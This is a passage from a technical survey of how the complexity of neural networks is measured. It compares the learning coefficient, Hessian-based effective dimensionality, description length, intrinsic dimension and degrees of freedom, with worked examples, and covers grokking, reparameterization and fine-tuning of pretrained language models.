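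**Volume codes.** In the two-part code by Urdshals and colleagues, a distribution's share of the parameter volume determines its code length. A smooth change of coordinates leaves the code length's terms in λ and m unchanged and affects only the bounded remainder.

For example, let p be a coin's probability of heads, and write p = sin²φ, with φ between 0 and 90 degrees. A narrow range around p = ½ covers only 64% as large a share of φ's values as of p's, so specifying that range takes 0.65 more bits with φ than with p. Around p = 0.01, the share is 3.2 times as large, so specifying the range takes 1.68 fewer bits. These differences don't grow with the number of tosses, n, whereas the leading term, ½ log₂ n, reaches 6.6 bits at 10,000 tosses. However, the differences can add up in a large network, where half a bit for each of a million weights makes 500,000 bits.

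Spreading probability evenly over φ is the same as using the Jeffreys prior for p. This prior gives equal weight to equally distinguishable distributions, whatever the coordinates. Urdshals and colleagues deliberately avoid it. It would also fail for a network with redundant weights, because the prior is proportional to the square root of the Fisher matrix's determinant, and redundant weights make that determinant zero.

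### Where the invariance of λ ends

The learning coefficient λ can change if the inverse of the reparameterization is not smooth. For example, let w = u³. Every real w has exactly one real cube root, so the set of functions is unchanged, but the slope of the cube root is infinite at zero. The loss w² becomes u⁶, and the values of u with a loss below ε form an interval of length 2ε^(1/6) instead of 2ε^(1/2), so 2λ falls from 1 to ⅓. The Hessian rank at the minimum falls from 1 to 0, while the codimension stays at 1.

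The change affects λ only when the solution is at zero. If the solution is at w = 1, the loss (w − 1)² becomes (u³ − 1)², and 2λ is still 1. The new coordinates therefore make the function at w = 0 simpler than its neighbors, as measured by λ. With 10,000 data points, its penalty λ log n drops from 4.6 to 1.5.

This happens because a uniform prior over u is not uniform over w, but concentrated near w = 0, with a density proportional to |w|^(−2/3). If one keeps the uniform prior over w and writes it in terms of u, the change of variables multiplies the density by 3u². Then h = 2 and k = 3 in the formula (h + 1)/(2k), so λ is again ½. The learning coefficient therefore depends on the function, its parameterization, and how volume is measured in parameter space.

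Lau and colleagues give a more extreme example, a model with one weight between 0 and 1:

f(x) = w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x).

Here f₁ is a simple function, such as the identity, and f₂ is a random lookup table. The model gives f₁ at w = 1, where λ = ½, and f₂ at w = 0, where λ = 1/16. The lookup table is simpler by this measure, although its shortest program is much longer. Lau and colleagues find the example contrived because the weights of a real network act more like source code than like a dial between two ready-made functions. They conjecture that λ may depend less on the choice of model among neural networks.

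The usual estimator of λ is less stable under reparameterization than λ itself. It samples weights near the solution and keeps them there with a penalty on Euclidean distance, which depends on the coordinates. For a quadratic loss, the estimate is half of N_eff. With a cut-off of 10, the quadratic approximation to (ab − 1)² therefore gives 0.14 at a = b = 1 and 0.48 at a = 10, b = 0.1, although λ is ½ at both points.

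Lau and colleagues rescaled two adjacent layers of a small ReLU network by factors spanning eight orders of magnitude, and their estimates stayed the same up to sampling error. But they adjusted the sampler by hand for each factor, because otherwise it would have needed impractically small steps. They note that in practice one would have to learn this adjustment from the samples. The test shows that the estimate can be invariant if one already knows the scaling.

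### Ways to deal with the choice of coordinates

Maddox and colleagues compare N_eff only between models with the same parameterization, which rules out arbitrary changes of units. But the networks in the (a, b) example share a parameterization and still differ in N_eff, so the comparison also relies on the assumption that training leaves the layers at similar scales.

Researchers disagree about how much invariance to demand. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) calls invariance necessary for a measure meant to track generalization, while *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) treats invariance to layer rescaling as desirable but optional. Both say that invariance isn't enough. For example, the codimension of the set of exact fits is invariant, but it typically equals n for both true and random labels.

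**Merging equivalent settings.** *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (2026) defines flatness on a space in which all parameter settings related by rescaling or by swapping units count as one point. In the (a, b) example, each point is a value of the product p = ab, and the loss is (p − 1)². Its second derivative with respect to p is 2 for all three networks. Flatness still depends on how one measures distance in this smaller space. For example, writing p = q³ would change the second derivative at the solution from 2 to 18.

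**Carry the metric along.** A metric is a matrix G that defines the squared length of a small step v as vᵀGv. In ordinary coordinates, G is the identity, so people leave it out. Kristiadi and colleagues show that this omission causes the trouble. Under a change of coordinates, G becomes JᵀGJ, just as H becomes JᵀHJ, so

G⁻¹H becomes J⁻¹(G⁻¹H)J,

which has the same eigenvalues as before. In the change of units above, the curvature of a shallow parameter rises from 0.001 to 100, but its entry in G rises from 1 to 100,000. Their ratio is still 0.001, and N_eff at z = 10 is still 9.2.

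Ignoring the metric can affect practical comparisons between models. Kristiadi and colleagues trained a network and approximated its log marginal likelihood as −212.7. When they rewrote the weights in a common form that separates each weight vector's length from its direction, the standard calculation gave −227.1. The term that measures fit was −143.4 both times.

This method guarantees consistency but doesn't determine which metric to start with. Any metric works if transformed correctly, but different metrics give different counts. The method also doesn't cover layer rescaling, which Kristiadi and colleagues leave to future work. If G is the identity at every point, the (a, b) network still has a curvature of 4 at one solution and 200 at another.

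The Fisher information matrix is a natural candidate for G because it measures distance by how much the predictions change. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) proves that a sharpness measure based on it is invariant at a minimum. But the Fisher matrix has no inverse when a network has redundant weights, so one has to modify it or ignore the directions in which it is zero. Another problem is that the Hessian and the Fisher matrix are proportional when a network trained with squared error fits its data exactly. Dividing one by the other then gives the same value in every direction in which they are nonzero, so the result contains no more information than the rank of the Hessian.

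**Measure the predictions.** Effective degrees of freedom describe how strongly a model's predictions follow the labels it trains on. Zhou and Landsittel (2026), in *Measuring Neural Network Complexity via Effective Degrees of Freedom*, apply a version that Ye introduced for models in general:

degrees of freedom = Σ ∂E[ŷᵢ]/∂μᵢ,

where μᵢ is the expected label of example i and ŷᵢ is the model's prediction for it after training. If a model always predicts the average of n labels, raising one label by 1 raises its own prediction by 1/n. The sum over all examples is 1, whether the model writes that average as one parameter or as the sum of a thousand. A model that memorizes every label has n degrees of freedom. For linear regression with a penalty of z times the squared length of the weights, the formula gives Σ h_i/(h_i + z), where the h_i are the eigenvalues of the matrix XᵀX formed from the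 inputs X. This is exactly N_eff(z).

Binary labels can't change by a small amount, so Zhou and Landsittel flip a few at a time, retraining the network after each batch, until they have flipped every label once. They repeat this process many times, then fit a line for each example that relates its prediction to its label, and add up the slopes. One set of their simulations used 200 examples and a network with three inputs, five hidden units and 26 weights.

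Zhou and Landsittel compared the result with a count based on cross-validation, which subtracts the log-likelihood of held-out data from that of the training data. The two values were similar only when the model described the data adequately. Otherwise the cross-validation count became less stable, which they attribute to its reliance on a correct likelihood.

Rewriting a trained network can't change its degrees of freedom, because they depend on the weights only through the predictions, but retraining it in new coordinates can. For example, Zhou and Landsittel train with weight decay, which penalizes the squared size of the weights, and a change of units alters which functions that penalty favors. Retraining in new coordinates can also change the length of a prequential code, which depends on the predictions that training produces at each stage.

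## Measures of a task and measures of a trained network

Prequential code length measures a dataset together with a way of learning it, while Hessian rank measures a network at one particular setting of its weights. People often use a measure of the task as evidence about the trained network, or the reverse, although the same task can have both simple and complex solutions.

### What each measure takes as input

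| Measure | What one has to supply | What the result describes |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic dimension | Architecture, ways of drawing the start and the directions, data, training algorithm, target performance | A task |
| Hessian rank and N_eff(z) | One parameter setting and a loss, plus a cut-off for N_eff | One network |
| Local learning coefficient (λ) | One parameter setting and the population loss | One network |
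| Two-part description length | One network, a code for its weights, data | One network and how well it fits |
| Prequential description length | Architecture, training algorithm, data in a fixed order | A dataset and a way of learning it |
| Counts from pruning or quantizing | One trained network, a method, a tolerance | One network |

A task here includes the architecture, the starting distribution and the target as well as the data.

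A low intrinsic dimension means that training can reach some good network by setting only a few numbers, so that network has a short description. Ordinary training usually ends at a different network, which may be much more complex.

A measure of a task can differ from a measure of a trained network. For example, Muta and Imaizumi describe a network with 23 weights whose correct output is always zero. Its simplest solutions meet only two constraints, so two random directions are enough to solve the task. But ordinary training could end at a solution where the first matrix blocks the signal, and 2λ is 5 there.

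A high λ in a trained network also doesn't show that the task is hard, because training may have missed a simpler solution. Even tasks with a high intrinsic dimension, such as learning shuffled labels, have many different solutions. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) reports that networks that memorize the same random labels from different initializations make substantially different predictions on new images.

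### Memorizing and generalizing solutions of one task

Addition modulo a prime number p works like addition on a clock with p hours. A network trains on some of the p² possible pairs of numbers and has to predict the sums of the rest. It can fit the training pairs early, fail on the others for a long time, and then learn to get them right, which researchers call grokking. The same training run can therefore produce a network that memorizes and later one that generalizes, while the task and its intrinsic dimension stay the same.

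In *Grokking as a Phase Transition between Competing Basins*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) derived λ for both kinds of solution. Their network has K hidden units, each of which squares its input and has 2p incoming and p outgoing weights.

**Memorizing.** They assume that the incoming weights stay at their random starting values and that training fits only the outgoing ones. The loss is then quadratic, and

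λ = ½ p · min(l, K),

where l is the number of dimensions that the outputs of random hidden units can span.

**Generalizing.** Let K_eff be the number of active units, meaning those with non-zero outgoing weights. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights by α and dividing its outgoing weights by α² changes nothing, so the 3p weights of each active unit supply 3p − 1 constraints. This gives

λ = ½ K_eff (3p − 1).

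For p = 53 and K = 1,024, l equals the number of pairs, 2,809, so the memorizing formula gives λ = 27,136. The generalizing formula gives 80,896 if all units stay active, and gives a lower value than the memorizing formula only if at most 343 of the 1,024 units are active.

The two formulas describe different models, so this doesn't mean the generalizing solution is more complex. Only the 54,272 outgoing weights can vary in the memorizing formula, while all 162,816 weights can vary in the generalizing one. If all the weights could vary at the memorizing solution too, its λ would be much higher, because random starting weights leave every unit active. A generalizing solution with fewer active units could then have the lower λ.

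The memorizing formula also assumes zero loss on all pairs, but a network that fails on held-out pairs has nonzero loss on them. The generalizing formula gives too high a value at this width. The loss contains only 53 × 2,809 = 148,877 squared errors, so an exact fit meets at most that many independent constraints, which limits λ to about 74,400 at a solution of this kind. The formulas therefore don't show which solution is simpler.

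Cullen and colleagues found more direct evidence by training such networks on 40% of the pairs and estimating λ during training, using only the training pairs. The estimate rose to a peak and then fell as the loss on held-out pairs fell, which is consistent with the network moving from a complex solution to a simpler one. Changing the sampler's settings changed the estimates by orders of magnitude, so they kept the settings fixed and compared only the trends.

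Cullen and colleagues also found that the final λ grew in proportion to the width K, although networks of every width learned to add correctly. The λ of a trained network is therefore a poor measure of the task. They infer that a wide network doesn't just contain a narrow network's solution plus some redundant units, but redundant units can raise λ by themselves. In the earlier example with one useful tanh unit and 99 unused ones, the unused units contributed 99 of the 110 constraints.

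Comparing λ between architectures is even riskier. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) mentions an experiment on fitting a sine wave, in which a wide ReLU network that memorized the data had a smaller λ than a linear model that was built from sine waves and generalized. It also reports 500 runs on addition modulo 53, of which only 168 grokked.

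### How the training method selects a solution

If a task has many solutions, the training method affects which one a network reaches. *NGD converges to less degenerate solutions than SGD* (Saghir, Raghavendra and colleagues, 2024) tested this on MNIST and a similar dataset of clothing images. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) follows the gradient computed on small batches of data. Natural gradient descent (NGD) first multiplies that gradient by the inverse of the Fisher matrix, which lengthens steps in directions where the predictions change slowly. In practice, one adds a multiple of the identity matrix to the Fisher matrix before inverting it, and with a large enough multiple, NGD turns into SGD.

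Networks trained with NGD had a higher estimated λ and a higher Hessian trace than those trained with SGD, across a range of sizes. Making NGD more like SGD lowered λ. In another experiment, training began with SGD until λ settled, then continued from the same weights with each method. The estimate often rose under NGD but stayed steady or rose more slowly under SGD. Raising SGD's learning rate a hundredfold at the switch did not raise λ, so larger steps alone probably don't explain the difference.

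Saghir and colleagues conclude that NGD steers training away from solutions with many flat directions. But the two measures are not independent evidence for this, because the usual estimate of λ also rises with curvature, even when the true λ stays the same. The results still show that training the same architecture on the same dataset can produce networks with clearly different local geometry.

Recent work on grokking separates the solution from the task more cleanly, because researchers know which algorithm the networks learn. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained networks with 256 units in each hidden layer to add modulo 31. They measured how many units in the first layer share the work by

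(Σ a_j)² / Σ a_j²,

where a_j is the length of unit j's vector of outgoing weights. If k units have equal outgoing weights and the rest have none, the result is k.

Training with Adam, a common algorithm that adapts the step size for each weight, gave about 154 effective units. Rescaling the gradients so that every unit in the layer received one of equal length, with nothing else changed, raised the count to about 254. Both networks represent numbers as angles and add the angles, and their test accuracies were close, at 99.8% and 97.6%. In layers of 2,048 units, the same change raised the count from 332 to 2,046.

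These counts affect the results of compression. Sager and colleagues could prune the concentrated networks further, while the spread-out ones were more robust to the deletion of random units. A pruning count for modular addition can therefore change several-fold with the training method, even when the networks use the same algorithm.

The learning rate can also determine whether a network generalizes at all. *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025) reports that, for addition modulo 127 with only 20% of the pairs, learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002 led to generalizing solutions and a rate of 0.005 led to memorizing ones. Cullen and colleagues, who used 40% of the pairs, found that higher learning rates shortened the delay before generalization and lowered the peak of λ. The two results don't seem to fit a single rule relating the learning rate to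 the simplicity of the solution.

### The same questions with different answers

A task also depends on how its training answers are written. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* changes only this, keeping the model and the questions the same. The questions come from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math problems, and the models are two versions of Google's Gemma 3, with about 1 billion and 4 billion weights.

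The researchers prepared 14 versions of the training set. In one, each answer was only the final number. Others added a short explanation, a long one, a computer program, or steps copied from unrelated problems. For each version, they trained low-rank updates of 20 different sizes on the small model and 30 on the large one. They recorded the smallest number of trained values at which training accuracy reached 63.0% for the large model and 24.3% for the small one. They kept these thresholds the same for all 14 versions, because a threshold of 90% of each version's own best accuracy would have been easier to reach for versions with a lower best accuracy.

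The accuracies in the table are averages (geometric means) over six test sets.

| Form of the answers | Values needed, large model (millions) | Accuracy | Values needed, small model (millions) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final number only | 5,246 | 7.2% | 119 | 1.8% |
| Very short, mostly equations | 533 | 22.1% | 31.5 | 4.4% |
| One or two sentences | 3.92 | 32.6% | 1.03 | 8.7% |
| The same with eight unrelated steps | 1,969 | 11.7% | 135 | 1.6% |
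| Unrestricted explanation | 2.05 | 42.0% | 7.34 | 8.3% |
| Program that a computer then runs | 1.49 | 46.2% | 1.03 | 11.8% |

Adding one or two sentences of explanation cut the large model's count by a factor of more than 1,000, even though the answers became longer. Across all 14 versions, a lower count went with higher test accuracy. The rank correlation was 0.93 for the large model and 0.75 for the small one, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Changing the threshold hardly affected these figures. Answer length predicted accuracy much less well, with correlations of 0.31 and 0.24. The predictability of each token under the untrained model was a better predictor than length, with correlations of 0.82 and 0.63.

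The number of bits needed to encode the answers with the original model was not a useful predictor, with correlations of −0.17 and −0.18. This number grows with the length of the text, whether or not the extra text helps, so a dataset that needs more bits can be easier to learn from than one that needs fewer.

The count also depends on whether the explanations are correct. When half of the one- or two-sentence explanations led to wrong answers, the large model's count rose from 3.92 million to 2,730 million. On a set of visual and pattern puzzles, however, answers without any explanation had the lowest count and the best accuracy, though this comparison covered only four forms of answer.

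The method uses low-rank updates to chosen matrices instead of random subspaces, so these counts are not intrinsic dimensions as Li and colleagues define them. The largest count exceeds the number of weights in the model because a full-rank update trains two matrices for every matrix it changes. The grid of sizes is also coarse, and the 14 versions have only six distinct counts on the small model. The ranking of the versions is more informative than the counts.

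The 14 versions also may not all pose the same task. A model that writes a program leaves the arithmetic to the computer, so it has less to learn. Reinforcement learning changes the task too, because the model learns from rewards for its own answers instead of from answers supplied to it.

Some changes to how a task is presented don't affect whether a network can learn it. Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Solution-Set Structure of Grokking on Latin Squares*, randomly renamed the rows, columns and results of the table for addition modulo 97. Written as a polynomial, the new table has about 9,000 terms instead of two. All 30 networks trained on such tables generalized, with a median accuracy of 100% on held-out entries. All 24 networks trained on irregular tables, whose polynomials looked just as complicated, got less than 0.2% of the held-out entries right. These networks have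 a separate set of weights for each row, column and result, so renaming them only reorders those weights.

### Converting between tasks and solutions

Taking the smallest value of a single-network measure over all the best solutions turns it into a measure of the task. For λ, this minimum is Watanabe's global learning coefficient. The λ of any one best solution is therefore an upper bound on the global coefficient, but a single training run isn't enough to determine how close the bound is. Description length can be minimized in the same way. The length of the shortest two-part code over all networks measures the complexity of the data relative to an architecture, and the code length for any particular network is an upper bound on it.

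The smallest 2λ can differ from the intrinsic dimension, even for exact solutions. The two are equal in the network with 23 weights, but for a sum of fourth powers, 2λ is half the intrinsic dimension.

Subspace training can also measure a trained network if it starts near a chosen solution, which takes the idea of burn-in further. One moves the weights a distance R from the solution in a random direction, then finds the smallest random subspace in which training recovers a low loss. For the quadratic loss with ten steep directions out of 1,000, the even-spread formula of Cheng and colleagues gave about 11 directions at R = 10 and a tolerance of 0.5. Near a solution with 100 steep directions, it predicts about 110. The result depends on R as well as on the solution. If R is too large, training may find a different solution, and if R is too small, the loss is within the tolerance before training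 starts.

A third approach is to determine whether all solutions of some kind share a property. Gu and colleagues consider every network that fits the training entries by a fixed margin with the smallest possible weights, because theory suggests that long training with weight decay tends towards such networks. A training set is "all-good" if all of these networks generalize, "mixed" if only some do, and "no-good" if none do. They prove that, for addition modulo q with a fixed share of the table as training data, the accuracy of even the worst such network approaches 100% as q grows. No number of successful training runs could establish this, because each run shows only that one solution generalizes.

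## How the measures change with width, depth and pretraining

Making a network wider or deeper always adds parameters, but the other measures may rise, fall or stay the same. Pretraining doesn't change the parameter count D, but it can greatly reduce how many quantities training has to set for a later task.

### Intrinsic dimension across 20 networks

Li and colleagues measured the intrinsic dimension of 20 fully connected networks with one to five hidden layers of 50 to 400 units, requiring each to reach 90% accuracy on MNIST. The largest network has 24.1 times as many parameters as the smallest (959,610 versus 39,760), but the intrinsic dimensions differed by a factor of only 1.33, and noise may explain much of that difference.

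Li and colleagues conclude that each extra parameter adds one dimension to the solution set. This holds exactly in the problem with ten sums, where doubling every block to 200 parameters raises D to 2,000 and the dimension of the solution set to 1,990, while the codimension stays at 10. It holds only loosely for the MNIST networks, because the settings that reach 90% accuracy form a thick region. They also warn that the figure of about 750 directions for MNIST may not hold for other fully connected networks.

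A large network restricted to 750 random directions differs from a small network with 750 weights. Li and colleagues trained 1,000 small fully connected networks in the ordinary way, and these needed more parameters to reach a given accuracy than large networks needed dimensions when trained in random subspaces. One reason is that a single hidden unit connected to all 784 pixels has 785 parameters.

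### Effective dimensionality and width

Maddox and colleagues trained 18-layer residual networks of increasing width on CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes. As width increased, the test loss fell, rose and fell again, a pattern called double descent. Once the networks were wide enough to fit the training data, N_eff fell along with the test loss. Maddox and colleagues suggest that the weights must be precise in a network that can only just fit the data, while a wider network has more flat solutions, which training finds more easily.

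They also varied the depth of convolutional networks. Among networks with near-zero training loss, deeper ones had a lower N_eff and a lower test loss than wide, shallow ones. Networks with the same D could differ in N_eff.

These results use only the 100 largest Hessian eigenvalues, so N_eff can't exceed 100 and leaves out any curvature spread over the rest. Maddox and colleagues found a similar pattern in networks small enough to compute every eigenvalue.

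Widening a network can also change the scale of its curvature, which is a harder problem. Suppose a model outputs the sum of its k parameters and has to output 1. With squared error, the Hessian's only non-zero eigenvalue is 2k. At a cut-off of 1, N_eff therefore rises from 0.95 to almost 1 as k goes from 10 to 1,000. If the model outputs the average instead, the eigenvalue is 2/k, and N_eff falls from 0.17 to 0.002. Both models can express the same functions at every width.

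Scale may also matter in a linear regression that Maddox and colleagues present as a simple case of double descent. The regression has 200 data points, 20 informative features and a growing number of random ones. They report that N_eff and the test error fall together once the model fits the data. But adding a feature can't lower N_eff at a fixed cut-off. XᵀX has the same non-zero eigenvalues as XXᵀ, and a new feature x adds xxᵀ to XXᵀ, which can't reduce any of its eigenvalues. So some other choice, such as rescaling the features, must explain the fall in N_eff.

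### Exact learning coefficients for deep linear networks

In the modular-addition networks of Cullen and colleagues, estimates of λ rose in proportion to width. In 2024, Miki Aoyagi derived the exact learning coefficient of deep linear networks, which have no activation functions, so each one computes the product of its weight matrices. *Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks* (2024) explains that the derivation assumes the correct function is also linear, with a rank no higher than the narrowest layer allows. *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (2025) also treats three-layer ReLU networks.

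Suppose all the matrices are 3 × 3 and the correct output is always zero. If the network has only one matrix, that matrix must be zero, which imposes nine constraints, so λ = 4.5.

With two matrices, the second must send every output of the first to zero. If the first has rank a, its rank imposes (3 − a)² constraints, and sending its a-dimensional output space to zero imposes 3a more. The total is 9, 7, 7 or 9 for a = 0, 1, 2 or 3, and the codimension is the smallest of these, 7. Since 2λ can't exceed the codimension, λ is at most 3.5, and Aoyagi's formula gives exactly 3.5.

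The table extends this to other depths and to correct functions of higher rank.

| Matrices | D | λ, correct output zero | λ, correct function of rank 1 | λ, correct function of rank 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 18 | 3.5 | 4 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 27 | 3 | 4 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 90 | 3 | 4 | 4.5 |

When the correct output is zero, the way to block the signal with the fewest constraints is to remove one dimension at each of three layers, which imposes 1, 2 and 3 constraints respectively. Adding more layers can't reduce the total. When the correct function has rank 3, no layer can remove a dimension, so depth makes no difference. Depth therefore lowers λ only if the function uses fewer dimensions than the layers can carry.

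For L matrices of size n × n, with a correct output of zero and n a multiple of L, the formula simplifies to

λ = n²(L + 1)/(4L).

With n = 100, going from one matrix to 100 raises D from 10,000 to a million and lowers λ from 5,000 to 2,525.

Width has the opposite effect here, raising λ until it levels off. In a network with three inputs, three outputs, two matrices and a correct output of zero, λ is 1.5 with one hidden unit, 2.5 with two, 3.5 with three, 4 with four, and 4.5 with five or more.

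Lau and colleagues point out that Aoyagi's theorem gives the global coefficient, so a trained network may have a higher λ. For example, if the first of three matrices is zero and the other two are invertible, λ is 4.5, the same as for a single matrix.

### Riemannian dimension

In *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, Li and Xu (2026) propose the Riemannian dimension, a measure based on the activations inside a trained network. They calculate it as follows.

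1. For each layer l, collect the activations that enter it for all n training inputs in a matrix F, and form FFᵀ. Its large eigenvalues belong to directions that the activations use heavily.
2. Multiply FFᵀ by the number of layers and by the square of a bound on how much later layers can amplify a change at layer l. Call the resulting eigenvalues g_k.
3. Choose a tolerance τ for the root-mean-square change in the network's outputs, and let R be roughly the length of the weight vector. Keep only the eigenvalues with g_kR² ≥ nτ²/2.
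4. With p_l units in layer l, add up over all layers

(p_l + p_{l−1}) · Σ ½ log(8R²g_k/(nτ²)) + log p_{l−1} + log n,

where the inner sum covers the eigenvalues that step 3 keeps.

An eigenvalue equal to the threshold adds 0.69 to the inner sum, and one 100 times as large adds 3.0, but no eigenvalue can add more than 1 to N_eff. Li and Xu prove that the total bounds the negative log-probability of drawing a network with nearly the same outputs from a suitable prior. The Riemannian dimension is therefore closer to a description length than to a count of directions, and it can exceed D.

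| Network | D (millions) | Riemannian dimension (millions) | Test error minus training error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, width 64, MNIST | 5.96 | 64.3 | 2.05 |
| Fully connected, width 512, MNIST | 8.43 | 53.2 | 1.86 |
| Fully connected, width 4,096, MNIST | 114.9 | 48.0 | 2.10 |
| Residual, 20 layers, CIFAR-10 | 0.27 | 8.80 | 7.52 |
| Residual, 32 layers, CIFAR-10 | 0.46 | 9.99 | 6.95 |
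| Residual, 56 layers, CIFAR-10 | 0.85 | 5.20 | 6.37 |
| Residual, 110 layers, CIFAR-10 | 1.72 | 2.58 | 5.76 |

In the fully connected networks, the Riemannian dimension fell by a quarter while D rose 19-fold. The number of eigenvalues above the threshold fell from 4,970 to 3,908, and nearly all of this drop came from a single layer that had 2,048 inputs in every network. Widening the last six layers from 64 to 4,096 inputs added almost no directions. The activations in each of these layers used 13 to 23 directions at the smaller width and 12 to 22 at the larger.

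The results for residual networks are less convincing. In the network with 110 layers, no eigenvalue at the input layer passed the threshold. Taken literally, this means changing the first layer's weights would barely affect the output, which is implausible for a network that classifies about 94% of new photographs correctly. Li and Xu developed the theory for fully connected networks and estimated the amplification by multiplying the norms of the later weight matrices. This product leaves out the shortcuts that carry signals around layers. A hundred norms of 0.9 multiply to about 0.00003, even if the shortcuts pass the signal on at full strength. Part of the fall with depth may therefore be an error in the estimate.

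### Fine-tuning a pretrained model

The networks Li and colleagues compared all started from random weights. In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020), Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta started instead from language models already trained on large amounts of text. They looked for the smallest random subspace in which fine-tuning (further training on a specific task) reached 90% of the accuracy of ordinary fine-tuning.

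The models are two sizes each of BERT, which Google released in 2018, and RoBERTa, which Facebook released in 2019. Storing 1,000 random directions for the largest model would have taken 1.42 terabytes, so the experiments used a structured random transformation that can be applied without being stored. In the version below, some of the trained numbers also set how strongly each layer changes.

| Model | Dimensions for MRPC | Dimensions for QQP |
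|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 1,608 | 8,030 |
| BERT-Large | 1,037 | 1,200 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 896 | 896 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 207 | 774 |

In both tasks, the model judges whether two pieces of text mean the same thing. MRPC has about 3,700 training examples and QQP about 363,000. Reaching 90% of full accuracy is fairly easy because there are only two possible answers. If ordinary fine-tuning gives 90% accuracy, the target is 81%, and random guessing already gives about 50%.

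Aghajanyan and colleagues pretrained RoBERTa-Base from scratch for 200,000 steps and measured the intrinsic dimension of six tasks every 10,000 steps. The intrinsic dimension fell steadily, although pretraining never used those tasks. They set each target accuracy by fully fine-tuning the same checkpoint, so better checkpoints had higher targets, yet they still needed fewer dimensions.

The evidence on model size is weaker. Larger models generally needed fewer dimensions, but Aghajanyan and colleagues compared existing models that differed in training as well as size. On QQP, BERT-Base needed nine times as many dimensions as RoBERTa-Base, a model of similar size.

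Pretraining resembles a much larger-scale version of the burn-in used by Larsen and colleagues. It moves the weights to a point from which training in a random subspace is more likely to reach a good solution. This can explain why network size made little difference when training started from random weights but seemed to help after pretraining.

### Learning with 13 numbers

The 13-number experiment by Morris and colleagues, on the open language model Qwen2.5-7B, went much further. The trained numbers control fixed random mixtures of the two directions that each weight matrix stretches most, called its leading singular vectors, and groups of matrices share the same number.

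On GSM8K, reinforcement learning reached 91% accuracy with 13 trained parameters and 95% with 120, while supervised training on written solutions reached 83% and 84%. Morris and colleagues suggest that in supervised training the model has to learn the wording of each solution along with the useful content. In reinforcement learning, the model attempted each problem four times and each attempt was rewarded as right or wrong, so the rewards carried at most four bits per problem on each pass through the data. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it, because the supervised model learned from other people's solutions while the reinforcement learning model learned from its own.

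Larger models in the Qwen2.5 family needed fewer trained parameters to reach 95% of the performance of full training. This comparison uses a single model family, unlike the 2020 comparison.

The number 13 is a poor measure of how hard the problems are, partly because the directions already reflect the model's pretraining. Llama models also needed about ten times as many numbers as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and Morris and colleagues note that Qwen may have seen similar problems during pretraining. They also suggest that the model already had the necessary knowledge and only had to change its style, for example by writing longer answers.

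The size of the gain also depends on the set-up. In a second experiment with harder training problems, the same model started at 88.2% on GSM8K and reached 91.8% by training 13 numbers, a gain of less than 4 points compared with 15 in the first experiment. Its average over six math benchmarks rose from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two thirds of the gain from training all 7.6 billion weights, which brought the average to 55.2%.

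### Good solutions near the pretrained weights

If tuning a few numbers can improve a pretrained model, random changes to its weights might sometimes improve it too. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) tested this by adding independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to every weight. They defined the solution density as the probability that such a change raises the score on a task by at least a chosen margin. In Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, the density rose with model size. Most of the successful changes helped on some tasks and hurt on others.

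Gan and Isola then tried thousands of random changes, kept the best 50 and chose each answer by a vote among the resulting models. On most tasks this matched or beat standard methods that used the same amount of computing for training, although those methods usually gave a single answer. On GSM8K, with a 3-billion-weight model, 19.0% of all answers became correct only because the format improved, and 12.3% because the model now solved the problem. This supports the suggestion that small updates partly change style.

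Gan and Isola connect these results to low intrinsic dimension, arguing that a few task-relevant directions lie within a broad region of good weights. But solution density doesn't count directions. For a small random change v, the change in score is approximately

g·v − ½vᵀHv,

where g is the gradient of the score and H measures how quickly the score curves downward. If each weight changes with standard deviation σ, the first term varies by about σ|g|, and the second lowers the score by ½σ²Σh_i on average. Suppose the first term has a standard deviation of one point. With negligible curvature, 16% of random changes gain at least one point. If curvature costs a steady five points, only about one change in 3.5 million gives any gain at all.

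Training can still succeed in the second case. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) studies a method that averages many random changes to a language model, weighted by their scores. The researchers found cases in which every changed model did worse than the original, but adding the average change to the original improved it. In the approximation above, the steady loss from curvature cancels in the average, which leaves a step along g. A low solution density therefore doesn't show that a task needs a large update.

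### Why λ can rise while later tasks get easier

Pretraining seems to raise one measure of complexity and lower another. Urdshals and colleagues found that the estimated λ of the Pythia models rose during training as the models became less compressible. In RoBERTa-Base, the intrinsic dimension of later tasks fell with pretraining. Urdshals and colleagues call the relation between the two measures "unclear".

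The two results don't conflict, because λ describes the whole model, while the intrinsic dimension of fine-tuning describes the step from that model to a new task. Suppose a new task has ten equally important constraints, each unmet constraint adds 1 to the loss, and the tolerance is 1. As in the problem with ten sums, d random directions remove a fraction d/10 of the starting loss on average.

| Stage of pretraining | Constraints the model meets | λ of the model | New task's constraints already met | Starting loss on the new task | Random directions needed |
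|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 50 | 25 | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| Later | 200 | 100 | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| Latest | 500 | 250 | 9 | 1 | 0 |

The model's λ rises tenfold, while the number of directions needed for the new task falls from nine to zero. The codimension of exact solutions to the new task stays at 10 throughout, so this fall depends on the tolerance.

Description length follows the same pattern. For RoBERTa-Large, the 207 numbers for MRPC take about 6,600 bits at 32 bits each, but they are useless without the pretrained weights, which take over 10 billion bits. Longer pretraining can store more information in those weights, leaving less for the fine-tuning update to encode.

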